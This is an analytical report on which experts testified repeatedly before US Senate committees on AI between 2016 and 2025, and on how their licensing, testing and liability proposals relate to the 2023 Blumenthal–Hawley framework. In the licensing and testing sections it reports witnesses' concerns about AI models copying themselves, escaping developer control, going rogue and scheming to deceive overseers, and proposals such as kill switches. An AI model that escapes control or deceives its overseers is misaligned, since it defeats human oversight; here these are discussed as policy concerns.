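# Recurring experts and shifting themes in US Senate AI hearings, 2016–2025

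## How Senate panels hear witnesses, and who testified more than once

Between 2016 and 2025, the US Senate's Judiciary and Commerce committees questioned computer scientists, law professors, campaigners, parents and company executives about artificial intelligence (AI). In 2023 and 2024, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, led a series of six hearings titled *Oversight of AI*. Partway through the series, in September 2023, they published a short statement of principles for a future AI law. Senators have since introduced bills on several of the same subjects.

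A handful of witnesses testified more than once over the decade. They may have had more influence than the others, but whether they deserve credit for a later proposal that resembles their testimony depends a good deal on how committees choose witnesses, because a senator who already favours an idea can invite someone to argue for it.

### How a hearing works

The Senate Commerce and Judiciary Committees cover different areas. When Commerce announced its 2019 hearing *Policy Principles for a Federal Data Privacy Framework in the United States*, it cited its jurisdiction over the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal enforcer of consumer privacy rules. Judiciary deals with the courts, criminal law, civil liberties, antitrust and intellectual property. Its Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law ran the Oversight of AI series, with Blumenthal as chair and Hawley as ranking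 member, the senior senator of the minority party. Proposals to give the FTC new powers over personal data therefore tend to start at Commerce, while proposals to let injured people sue tend to start at Judiciary.

Both committees have held hearings that bear on Section 230, a provision of the 1996 Communications Decency Act. Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A person defamed by a post can sue its author but usually not the site that carried it. A second clause protects services that remove material in good faith. Section 230 does not protect services from federal criminal law, intellectual property claims, or liability for content they helped create or develop. Because of that last limit, lawyers disagree about whether it protects a company whose chatbot writes the harmful words.

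Witnesses testify only by invitation. According to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's guide to arranging witnesses, committee staff identify candidates and often interview them before the chair sends a formal letter. Committees generally try to get a range of views, but they may invite people who hold only one. Senate rules let a majority of the minority party's members call their own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing. Senators seldom invoke this rule because the parties usually agree on the list. According to the service's *Senate Committee Hearings* guide to the "minority witness rule", the majority still controls the scheduling even when the rule is invoked.

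Witnesses generally file a written statement at least a day ahead and then deliver a shortened version aloud. Senators then question them, often alternating between the parties. Some committees limit each senator to five minutes per witness until every senator present has had a turn, according to the Congressional Research Service's guide to testimony, *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). Senators can also send written questions after the hearing. *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media* (Torney, 2025) shows the usual timing. After a hearing on chatbots on 16 September 2025, senators submitted questions on 23 September, and Robbie Torney, of a children's media charity, answered on 21 October. One question was about the barriers big platforms put in the way of independent safety research. Written exchanges like this never appear on the hearing video, so comparing testimony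 with a bill requires the written record too.

Ban, Park and You, in *How Are Politicians Informed?*, assembled data on 74,082 hearings in both chambers between 1960 and 2018, with 755,540 witnesses. They describe the committee chair as the gatekeeper who controls invitations. When a committee has no bill to consider, it calls more people from universities, think tanks and government agencies, who can supply analysis. When it has a bill, it calls more people from trade associations, unions and membership groups, whose testimony helps to show how the bill would be received and to build a case for it. Ban and colleagues attribute the difference to incentives, since members have nothing to defend until the chair has taken a position.

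The AI hearings fit the first pattern only in part. Their titles name subjects rather than bills, and university witnesses sit on 13 of the 18 panels in the table below. The same finding would also lead us to expect federal officials, but they are almost absent. The closest to a federal official is a scientist from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who testified in 2016.

Ban and colleagues also studied what happened after Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, an in-house source of scientific advice, in 1995. The House committees that had relied most on information from within Congress then called far fewer technical and scientific witnesses. Committees with less expertise of their own might also return to witnesses they already know, but this is a guess that the study did not test.

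### The main hearings, 2016–2025

*Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Cruz's office, describes the hearing in the first row as the first in Congress devoted solely to AI. Witnesses who sat on more than one of these panels are in bold. The table leaves out hearings on narrower subjects such as copyright, so a witness listed only once may have testified at others.

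| Date | Committee | Subject | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Nov 2016 | Commerce | The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence | Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Steve Chien (NASA laboratory), Andrew Futreal (MD Anderson Cancer Center), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft), Andrew Moore (Carnegie Mellon) |
| 12 Dec 2017 | Commerce | Machine learning and AI | Cindy Bethel (Mississippi State), Daniel Castro (Information Technology and Innovation Foundation), **Victoria Espinel** (BSA), Edward Felten (Princeton), Dario Gil (IBM) |
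| 27 Feb 2019 | Commerce | Federal privacy law | Michael Beckerman (Internet Association), Brian Dodge (Retail Industry Leaders Association), **Victoria Espinel** (BSA), **Woodrow Hartzog** (Northeastern), Jon Leibowitz (21st Century Privacy Coalition), Randall Rothenberg (Interactive Advertising Bureau) |
| 25 Jun 2019 | Commerce | Algorithms and persuasive technology | **Tristan Harris** (Center for Humane Technology), Rashida Richardson (AI Now Institute), Maggie Stanphill (Google), Stephen Wolfram (Wolfram Research) |
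| 27 Apr 2021 | Judiciary | Algorithms and amplification | Monika Bickert (Facebook), Lauren Culbertson (Twitter), Joan Donovan (Harvard), **Tristan Harris** (Center for Humane Technology), Alexandra Veitch (YouTube) |
| 8 Mar 2023 | Judiciary | Platform liability and Section 230 | Jennifer Bennett (Gupta Wessler), **Hany Farid** (Berkeley), Mary Anne Franks (Miami), Eric Schnapper (University of Washington), Andrew Sullivan (Internet Society) |
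| 16 May 2023 | Judiciary | Oversight of AI: rules | **Sam Altman** (OpenAI), Gary Marcus (New York University), Christina Montgomery (IBM) |
| 25 Jul 2023 | Judiciary | Oversight of AI: principles for regulation | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio (Montreal), Stuart Russell (Berkeley) |
| 12 Sep 2023 | Judiciary | Oversight of AI: legislation | William Dally (NVIDIA), **Woodrow Hartzog** (Boston University), **Brad Smith** (Microsoft) |
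| 12 Sep 2023 | Commerce | Transparency in AI | **Victoria Espinel** (BSA), Sam Gregory (WITNESS), Ramayya Krishnan (Carnegie Mellon), Rob Strayer (Information Technology Industry Council) |
| Jan 2024 | Judiciary | Oversight of AI: journalism | Danielle Coffey (News Media Alliance), Jeff Jarvis (City University of New York), Curtis LeGeyt (National Association of Broadcasters), Roger Lynch (Condé Nast) |
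| Apr 2024 | Judiciary | Oversight of AI: election deepfakes | Zohaib Ahmed (Resemble AI), Ben Colman (Reality Defender), Rijul Gupta (Deep Media), David Scanlan (New Hampshire) |
| 11 Jul 2024 | Commerce | Privacy and AI | Ryan Calo (University of Washington), Amba Kak (AI Now Institute), Morgan Reed (ACT), Udbhav Tiwari (Mozilla) |
| 17 Sep 2024 | Judiciary | Oversight of AI: insiders | David Evan Harris (Berkeley), Margaret Mitchell (formerly Google), William Saunders (formerly OpenAI), Helen Toner (Georgetown) |
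| 19 Nov 2024 | Commerce | AI-enabled fraud | **Justin Brookman** (Consumer Reports), **Hany Farid** (Berkeley), Mounir Ibrahim (Truepic), Dorota Mani (a victim's mother) |
| 8 May 2025 | Commerce | Computing and AI competition | **Sam Altman** (OpenAI), Michael Intrator (CoreWeave), **Brad Smith** (Microsoft), Lisa Su (AMD) |
| 21 May 2025 | Judiciary | AI deepfakes | **Justin Brookman** (Consumer Reports), Suzana Carlos (YouTube), Mitch Glazier (Recording Industry Association of America), Martina McBride (singer), Christen Price (National Center on Sexual Exploitation) |
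| 16 Sep 2025 | Judiciary | AI chatbots | "Jane Doe", Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine (parents), Mitch Prinstein (American Psychological Association), Robbie Torney (Common Sense Media) |

### Who came back

Five people other than company executives count as recurring witnesses, meaning they testified in at least two hearings on AI, algorithms, or the data and platform rules that govern them.

Victoria Espinel, who heads the software trade association BSA | The Software Alliance, has the longest record of testimony. She testified at the Senate Commerce Committee's *Committee Announces Hearing to Examine the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), on privacy in 2019, and at the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor who works on privacy, was on the 2019 panel with her. Both testified again on 12 September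 2023, Espinel at the Commerce hearing and Hartzog at the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023).

Tristan Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a group that criticizes how social media hold users' attention. He testified at the Senate Commerce Committee's *Optimizing for Engagement* (2019) and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Algorithms and Amplification* (2021). David Evan Harris, who testified in 2024, is a different witness.

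 The two men merely share a surname, and only Tristan Harris came back.

Hany Farid, a Berkeley computer scientist who specialises in detecting manipulated images, testified at the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing *Platform Accountability* (2023) and then at the Commerce Committee's *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams* (2024). Justin Brookman, who directs technology policy at Consumer Reports, testified with Farid at the fraud hearing. Six months later, Brookman testified at the Judiciary Committee's hearing on deepfakes, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025). Deepfakes are realistic images, audio or video of a person made or altered with AI.

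Only two of the five, Espinel and Brookman, testified more than once at hearings whose stated subject was AI. Hartzog and Farid each testified at one such hearing, and Harris's two hearings were about social media algorithms.

The broad count rises to seven if it includes two people whose earlier hearings were not closely related to AI. Ryan Calo, a law professor, was on the witness list for the Senate Commerce Committee's *Exploring Augmented Reality* (2016), two weeks before the first AI hearing, and returned in 2024 to discuss privacy and AI. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist, testified on children's safety online in February 2023 and on chatbots in 2025. Two scholars of platform law whom a reader might expect are not among the seven, because Mary Anne Franks sat on only one panel in the table and Daphne Keller sat on none.

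Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, also pass the strict test, having testified in the Oversight of AI series in 2023 and then before Commerce on 8 May 2025. They form a separate group because they came as heads of companies that any AI law would regulate, which gives senators a reason to call them back regardless of what they think of the advice.

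Counting individual witnesses also misses how often the same organisations return. OpenAI sent Brockman in 2016 and Altman in 2023. IBM sent Gil and then Montgomery, and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, sent Richardson and then Kak. An institution can argue for one position for years without any one person testifying twice.

### The Oversight of AI series

The appendix to Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, shows that no one testified twice within the series. It lists 21 witnesses over six hearings and about 15 hours of testimony. Marcus, Russell and Bengio, perhaps the best-known scientists on the list, each appear once there and once in the table above.

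Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation, then coded their testimony for recurring themes in passages of one to six lines. Leach found three shared narratives. The first is that AI promises enormous benefits. In May 2023, Altman spoke of AI one day helping to cure cancer and address climate change, but added that current systems could not do so. Blumenthal named the same two benefits in July without that qualification. The second is that AI is inevitable, so a pause is not worth discussing. The third, which Leach calls "AI nationalism," is that American companies carry American values and that heavy regulation would resemble the Chinese model or give China the lead.

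The quotations show senators and executives talking in similar terms, but they are weaker evidence for Leach's larger claim that the senators adopted those terms from the industry. Leach coded alone and looked for industry-dominated framings from the start. The paper gives representative examples but no count of how often each narrative appears or is contradicted. Leach also writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation to slow AI or limit the companies' power. That is hard to reconcile with Blumenthal's own proposal, six weeks after the July hearing, to require developers of advanced models to obtain a licence.

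The description of the witnesses as overwhelmingly from industry is also inaccurate. Leach's text counts "ten of sixteen" as industry, but the appendix lists 21 names. It labels eight of them as technology industry only. Adding Marcus, Bengio and Mitchell, whom Leach labels as both research and industry, makes 11, a bare majority. The total reaches 13, or 62 per cent, only if it includes Toner and Saunders, whom Leach classes as formerly of the industry.

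### The closed forums

Senators also heard from experts in private. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised AI Insight Forums with Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. Fortune (2023) reported that the first, held behind closed doors on 13 September 2023, brought together almost two dozen technology executives, advocates, civil rights groups and labour leaders. The guest list in VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed-door* includes Altman and Tristan Harris.

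At least three other witnesses from the table took part in later sessions. Castro says in his *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that he attended the forum on privacy and liability, which Schumer (2023) dates to 8 November in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*. Bengio and Russell contributed to the forum on risk, according to *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Schumer's office. The office published participants' prepared statements from that session, but these don't show what senators asked or which answers influenced them. A witness with one public hearing may therefore have had other chances to persuade senators that are much harder to trace.

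### The 2023 framework and three tests for influence

Blumenthal and Hawley called their statement of principles the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act. The copy from Senator Blumenthal's office carries the date 7 September 2023 in its file name. It is not a bill, and it has five headings:

1. Establish a Licensing Regime Administered by an Independent Oversight Body
2. Ensure Legal Accountability for Harms
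3. Defend National Security and International Competition
4. Promote Transparency
5. Protect Consumers and Kids

Three tests help in judging whether a witness influenced this framework or a later bill. The testimony has to come before the framework or bill. The two texts should share an unusual mechanism or phrase, since many witnesses at technology hearings ask for common measures like transparency. No other source, such as an earlier bill, a foreign law or a company's published proposal, should explain the similarity better.

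The framework followed the hearings of 16 May and 25 July 2023, so Altman, Marcus, Montgomery, Amodei, Bengio and Russell all testified early enough to influence it. So did Farid, who had testified before Blumenthal's subcommittee in March, and Hartzog, who had testified on privacy in 2019. Dally, Smith and Hartzog testified before the same subcommittee on 12 September, after the framework, so that testimony could only be a reaction to it. The Insight Forums began a day later, so they could have influenced the bills that followed but not the framework. However, staff often talk to witnesses before a hearing, so a senator's office may have heard an idea before the witness first stated it in public.

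One of Leach's examples shows how the tests work. To illustrate the narrative of inevitability, Leach quotes Dally telling senators that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker used it first, at the May hearing, and Dally spoke in September, as the date on Miller (2023), in *Transcript*, confirms. The phrase is also a cliché that either man could have picked up anywhere.

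Even a match that passes all three tests could result from how the witnesses were chosen. Blumenthal co-wrote the framework and chaired the subcommittee that invited them. If he already leaned towards licensing in the spring of 2023, he had reason to call people who would recommend it, and their testimony would then resemble his proposal without having caused it.

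## Licensing, testing and catastrophic risk

The witnesses at the first AI hearing, in November 2016, mainly called for more federal spending on basic research and more computing students, but they also wanted more work on evaluating the security, safety and ethics of AI, according to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016).

*Statement of Greg Brockman* put the government's unclassified spending on AI at about $1.1 billion in 2015 and cited evidence that the best level of funding for basic research is two to four times what governments spend. Brockman also wanted officials to track progress through public contests and regular monitoring, so that they could tell real advances from hype. He wrote that AI was moving from narrow systems that do one thing well to general ones that handle many tasks. At the hearing, though,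 he guessed that general AI was "ten to a hundred years away", according to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness*. Moore called the systems of the day "idiot savants".

Horvitz (2016), in *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the fullest list of dangers, including attacks on AI systems, covert manipulation of people's beliefs, and the possibility that a system might alter its own operating parameters. He treated all of these as subjects for research. He suggested best practices for testing and reporting, and perhaps formal industry standards later, provided they did not impede innovation. Moore (2016), in *Testimony Submitted to the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation*, called for a science of AI safety because the usual methods of verifying software do not fully apply to systems that keep learning.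 He wanted regulation mostly to support AI's development, and warned that without progress on regulation, American inventions would become established abroad.

Witnesses had already raised the technical concerns in 2016. Brockman and Horvitz both cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper from that year. Its first author, Dario Amodei, testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee in 2023. By then, several witnesses thought the dangers were much closer.

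### What the 2023 witnesses asked for

At the first Oversight of AI hearing, on 16 May 2023, Altman asked for a licensing regime, under which developers would have to register with a public body and satisfy it before building or releasing certain models. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the hearing, he proposed a new agency that would license work above some level of capability and could revoke licences. The agency would also set safety tests, which might include checking whether a model can copy itself and escape its developer's control. Independent experts would audit the results.

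Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models should need a licence. Altman said the easiest threshold to set was the amount of computing used to train a model, though it would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He did not think the models of 2023 needed a licence. He intended the scheme for the more powerful systems that would come on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

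Marcus also wanted an agency, but he based his case on the unreliability of existing chatbots, so a senator could accept it without believing any forecast about superhuman machines. He thought AGI might be 50 years away. He modeled the agency on the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medicines before they go on sale. A developer would have to argue that a product's benefits outweighed its harms, and outside scientists would check the argument before the product reached something like 100 million people. The agency would also monitor the product after release and could recall it.

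Montgomery, of IBM, wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. The riskiest uses would get the strictest rules, and companies would have to assess their effects on the public. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether a new agency should regulate the technology, she said she did not think so, since existing regulators could handle many of the issues. She conceded that some tools might need a licence, and later agreed with Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine a specialised agency. Senator Mazie Hirono thought regulating by use would be difficult because the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. A regulator could not classify a general-purpose model by a single use before its release.

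Marcus had signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. But when Hawley asked about a pause, Marcus said he would rather hold back wide deployment until developers had made a good safety case. Altman objected to a pause of fixed length and wanted models to pass safety standards instead. He said OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months.

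The July hearing dealt much more directly with catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of very large harm through, for example, help with biological weapons or loss of human control. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described a six-month study his company had done with biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks, and the study found that AI tools could already fill in some of those steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from that, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years (Senate Judiciary Committee record, 25 July).

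He asked for compulsory testing of models for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release, with outside testers and government security experts taking part. But he warned that the science of testing was in its infancy, and that developers could not easily find every bad behaviour without first releasing a model widely. He therefore wanted more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. Without good measurement, he said, the regulatory apparatus would be a rubber stamp. Altman's plan has the same problem, since a licence based on dangerous capabilities depends on reliable tests for them.

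Bengio wanted licences for both people and organisations, with standard duties to evaluate and reduce harm. He was more worried than Amodei about AI that escapes human control. He told senators, without explaining the calculation, that good regulation might cut the chance of a "rogue AI" by a factor of 100. He also wanted several secure laboratories, overseen by more than one country, to develop defences in case regulation failed. One of his reasons was that a democracy working alone on such systems might stop being a democracy.

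Russell backed licensing, outside testing, a national agency and an international body. He also called for an absolute right for people to know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine, a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill human beings, and a mandatory kill switch that shuts a system down if it breaks into other computers or copies itself. He wanted the government to force companies to withdraw systems that broke set rules, for example by defaming real people or helping terrorists build biological weapons. He argued that a company facing a recall would have a strong reason to learn how its own system works.

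| Witness | New agency? | Licence? | What would bring the rules into play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Yes | Yes | Dangerous capabilities or, more simply, the computing used in training |
| Marcus | Yes, at Cabinet level | Yes, after a safety review | Release to a very large public |
| Montgomery | No at first, then open to one | Possibly, for some tools | A high-risk use |
| Amodei | Asked for more money for NIST | Asked for compulsory tests | A new and more powerful model |
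| Bengio | Wanted national and international regulation | Yes | Who has access, how well the system follows human values, how capable it is, and how far it can act |
| Russell | Yes | Yes | A breach of set rules, for recalls |

At the Senate Judiciary subcommittee's hearing on 12 September 2023, Smith welcomed the framework as a strong step and supported licensing for advanced models. Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, called uncontrollable general AI science fiction, arguing that people will always decide how much power to give a model. Seven weeks earlier, Russell and Bengio had told the same subcommittee that people might lose the ability to make that decision.

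### The licensing clause

The framework's licensing clause covers companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, and companies that develop models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. It therefore combines Altman's approach, which is based on how powerful a model is, with Montgomery's, which is based on how it is used. It also goes further than either of them asked. Altman had said that current models did not need a licence, but the senators named GPT-4, his company's current model.

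To get a licence, according to the text from Senator Blumenthal's office, a developer would have to register information about its models and maintain four programmes:

- risk management
- pre-deployment testing
- data governance, meaning control over the data that goes into a model
- reporting of adverse incidents

The oversight body could audit companies that seek licences. It would work with other enforcers, and Congress would consider letting state attorneys general enforce the rules alongside it. The body would also report on economic effects such as job losses, which Blumenthal had called his biggest nightmare in May. Its staff would follow strong conflict-of-interest rules, meant to stop the industry from capturing the agency and to limit the movement of officials between the two.

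The clause easily passes the first of the three tests for influence, timing. Blumenthal's statements are better evidence than the dates alone. When he opened the May hearing, he proposed testing, disclosure, liability, researcher access and limits on use, but not a licence or a new agency. Near the end, he warned that companies would "run circles around" a new agency that lacked scientific expertise. By 25 July he had "come to the conclusion" that some kind of regulatory agency was needed, and he put licensing first in a list of standards he said built on the previous hearing.

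In the public record, this is about as close as a senator comes to saying that testimony changed his mind, but it is unclear which witness, if any, changed it. Graham argued in May for a licensing agency modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Senator Peter Welch had introduced a bill for a digital regulator the year before. Blumenthal had also met Altman and Montgomery privately before they testified.

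The second test is whether the framework and the testimony share an unusual mechanism, and here the match is poor. The framework omits Altman's self-copying test, Russell's kill switch and recalls, and Bengio's network of laboratories. Its provisions are fairly ordinary regulation. Its pre-deployment testing fits what Altman, Marcus and Amodei requested, but it is harder to credit any one witness when three asked for the same thing.

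The third test is whether there were other possible sources, and there were. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU AI Act already required risk management, data governance and incident reporting for high-risk systems, and Montgomery and Senator Chris Coons discussed the European approach in May. *Governing AI*, a Microsoft policy paper published on 25 May 2023, had proposed licences for highly capable models. The hearings probably helped persuade Blumenthal to support an agency, but the particular conditions could easily have come from elsewhere.

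The conflict-of-interest rules more clearly came from the senators themselves. Hawley said in May that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to regulate. Marcus also raised the danger of capture at that hearing, but Hawley was already aware of it.

Microsoft's *Governing AI* is also the most likely source of the phrase "safety brakes" in the framework's section on consumers and children. Smith's testimony came too late to be the source. The paper called for safety brakes that would let people slow or stop AI controlling critical infrastructure, such as the electrical grid. The senators may have borrowed the phrase without its original meaning. Their safety brakes include telling people when AI is making decisions about them and giving them a right to human review, neither of which would stop a runaway system.

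### Capture, small firms and open models

Conflict-of-interest rules address only part of the problem of regulatory capture. Marcus worried that Congress would appear to act while imposing rules so burdensome that only the largest companies could comply. Hawley wanted to address capture by letting injured people sue, and the framework includes that right alongside the licence. Blumenthal worried more about expertise, because an honest agency can still fail to understand what it regulates.

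Russell estimated that about $10 billion a month was going into companies trying to build AGI, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation. He thought recalls would help because companies would have to spend their own money proving that a system was safe. That would move much of the cost to industry, but someone in government would still have to recognise a violation and order the recall.

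Altman proposed a threshold high enough to leave out start-ups and independent researchers. He conceded that a smaller model could still do great harm, so these smaller developers would need to follow some rules. Booker worried that a few companies would control the technology. Altman saw some benefit in having only a few developers at the leading edge, because regulators would have fewer to watch. The prospect frightened Marcus, because those companies could shape what people believe using data that nobody outside had seen.

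Open models divided the witnesses more sharply. Their developers publish the trained weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can run or alter them. Altman wanted to protect open-source work below the threshold. Bengio wanted governments to stop further releases of large trained models. He said training one might cost $100 million, but adapting a published one to run a trolling campaign would cost very little. In 2016 Brockman had called the loss of openness the biggest risk. The framework does not mention open models. Its wording would cover a company that developed one as powerful as GPT-4, but licensing that company would not give the government control over other people who later modify the model.

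Altman also warned that China or another country might move faster if regulation slowed American companies too much, a risk that applies to any licence. Russell, who had visited China's main AI institutions the month before he testified, thought people had slightly overstated the threat from China at that point. He said Chinese developers had mostly built weaker copies of American systems, though he did not doubt their government's intention to lead.

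### After the framework

The warnings became more specific at the insiders' hearing on 17 September 2024, which Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press transcribed. Saunders, who had left OpenAI, said the company's newest system was the first to show steps towards biological weapons risk. He also described periods when hundreds of engineers could have stolen the company's most advanced models. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said many people inside the leading companies took the possibility of human extinction seriously. Both asked for more outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers. David Evan Harris called voluntary self-regulation a myth and urged senators to act on the framework they already had.

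Altman had moved the other way by the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing on 8 May 2025. Senator Ted Cruz, now the committee's chair, asked him about a European-style system in which companies need approval before releasing AI. Altman said it would be "disastrous". All four witnesses, including Smith, urged a hands-off approach. Cristiano Lima-Strong of Tech Policy Press called the hearing a notable shift in posture for some of the industry's leaders.

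The political setting probably explains at least some of Altman's change. In 2023 he mentioned the danger of falling behind China, but as a risk to manage while setting up an agency. In 2025 competition was the subject of the hearing, and the chair opposed heavy regulation. The change is hard to explain by the technology, since in 2023 he wanted licences for future, more capable models, and by 2025 the models were more capable.

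Hawley and Blumenthal continued without the industry's support. In September 2025 they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over material such as code, training data and model weights. The department would test for dangers including loss of control, use by hostile actors, and scheming, in which a model deceives the people overseeing it. A developer that released a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

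This is weaker than a licence because the department cannot block a model's release over a bad test result. A developer must cooperate before releasing a model, but the bill sets no score that the model must reach. The department would use what it learned to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, so the bill postpones the decision about licensing until there is more evidence. That partly answers Amodei's complaint that the science of testing was too young to support firm rules.

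The bill is closer to the July 2023 testimony than the framework was, because it names loss of control as something to test for. Its threshold also uses the measure Altman had called the easiest. But President Biden's executive order on AI had used the same threshold, 10^26 operations, in October 2023, and is a much more direct source for the number than anything Altman said.

A year after the bill appeared, senators were still hearing about loss of control, though outside the two committees that had led on the subject. On 30 September 2026, Chris Painter, Marius Hobbhahn and Daniel Kokotajlo testified to a Homeland Security subcommittee about the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

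## Liability and Section 230

Licensing and testing are meant to prevent harm before a company releases a model, while liability applies after someone is injured and sues. Hawley trusted lawsuits more than any new agency, which he expected the industry to capture. An AI company that is sued may first try to have the case dismissed under Section 230.

### Whose words are a chatbot's?

A chatbot company can probably show that it runs an online service. A libel suit treats the company as a publisher, but a suit over a missing safety feature may not. The company will have the most difficulty showing that someone else provided the words, because the chatbot generates the sentences itself.

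Suppose a 15-year-old asks a chatbot how to lose weight quickly. It recommends a diet so severe that she ends up in hospital, and her parents sue.

If the company is immune, the case will probably end before the parents see any internal documents. The company would argue that the girl supplied the prompt and that other people wrote the text the model learned from. This argument is strongest if the chatbot only displayed a passage from a diet website and weak if it wrote the plan itself.

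If the company is not immune but the parents must prove fault, they have to show that the company was careless and that this caused the illness. They might find records showing that testers had seen the chatbot give children such advice and that the company released it anyway. A company that had tested thoroughly and fixed the problems it found could win.

Under strict liability, the parents would not have to prove carelessness, so even a careful company could have to pay. They would still have to show that the chatbot caused the harm and, in an ordinary product case, that it was defective. For design defects, many American courts ask whether a reasonable, safer design was available, which is close to asking whether the company was at fault.

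Calo, the law professor who testified in 2016 and 2024, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Families would then have to prove negligence, which is harder without an agreed standard for reasonable safety practice.

### From content to design

The parents in the example could also sue over how the company built the chatbot, rather than over what it said. Tristan Harris had made the policy case for this approach before chatbots were common. In 2019 he told the Commerce Committee that apps hold people's attention through features such as the endlessly scrolling feed, which he compared to a glass that keeps refilling so that the drinker never knows when to stop. He thought companies that know so much about their users should owe them duties like those of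 a doctor or lawyer. In 2021 he told a Judiciary subcommittee that removing bad posts would not solve the problem, because the companies' business depended on keeping people addicted and outraged.

A week after the 2021 hearing, a federal appeals court decided *Lemmon v. Snap*. Three teenagers had died in a car crash in Wisconsin while using a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed, 123 miles an hour. Their parents argued that the company had negligently designed a product that encouraged fast driving. The court held that Section 230 did not block the claim, because the claim concerned the filter and not anything users had posted.

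Farid built his testimony of 8 March 2023 around this case. He wanted Congress to limit Section 230's protection to harm that comes only from hosting users' content, leaving companies responsible for their own design. He said that a search company and its users both want relevant results, whereas YouTube recommends videos users haven't asked for to keep them watching advertisements. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he said 70 per cent of watched videos come from recommendations.

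Schnapper had just argued *Gonzalez v. Google* before the Supreme Court for the family of a woman killed in a terrorist attack. The family blamed YouTube for recommending Islamic State videos. Schnapper told senators that a website that only carries other people's material is like a postman delivering a plain brown envelope, but that websites now promote material to make money. When Hawley asked how Congress should change the law, he declined to suggest wording on the spot.

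In *Testimony of Dr. Mary Anne Franks* (2023), Franks proposed wording that would remove immunity from services that encourage or make money from harmful speech, or show "deliberate indifference" to the harm it causes. She would also replace the word "information" in the statute with "speech", so that a company would have to show that what it was defending was speech. Schnapper doubted this second change would work, since lawyers could interpret "speech" to include everything Congress had removed.

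Franks differed from Farid over how to write the law. She accepted the distinction between design and content but thought it would be hard to put into a statute. She also warned against exceptions for particular kinds of harm. She cited the 2018 law that removed immunity for sex trafficking, which had unintended effects on people whose concerns Congress had not heeded.

Sullivan, the head of the Internet Society, a charity that promotes an open internet, defended Section 230 at the same hearing. In his written testimony, *Statement of Andrew Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2023), he pointed out that the law protects users as well as companies. Someone who shares a restaurant review is not liable if it turns out to be defamatory, and a volunteer who runs a town discussion group is not liable for what its members post. He argued that even a narrow amendment could do nearly as much damage as repeal, because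 a small service can go bankrupt defending a lawsuit it would eventually win. He suggested a general privacy law instead.

Blumenthal answered that community websites were not the ones pushing content about suicide or eating disorders to children. Farid similarly said that small platforms have small problems. These are fair points about who causes most of the harm, but they don't answer Sullivan's concern about legal costs, since a person can sue a small website over a single post.

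Near the end, Blumenthal asked about AI. Farid replied that when a company's own system generates the content, "there's no immunity". Jennifer Bennett, a lawyer who had recently won a Section 230 appeal, reached much the same conclusion by asking whether the harm came from what someone else said or from what the company did. Franks did not want to treat AI as a separate category. Sullivan called AI output another piece of content that "somebody else has made", but did not make clear whom he meant.

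### Altman's answer and the June 2023 bill

At the May 2023 hearing, Senator Graham asked Altman whether OpenAI was claiming that Section 230 covered its product. Altman said he did not think the law was "even the right framework" and called for a new approach. When Graham asked whether a person harmed by the product could sue under existing law, Altman said the question was beyond his legal expertise. Later, when Hawley proposed a federal right to sue, Altman asked whether people couldn't already sue and said he would welcome clearer laws.

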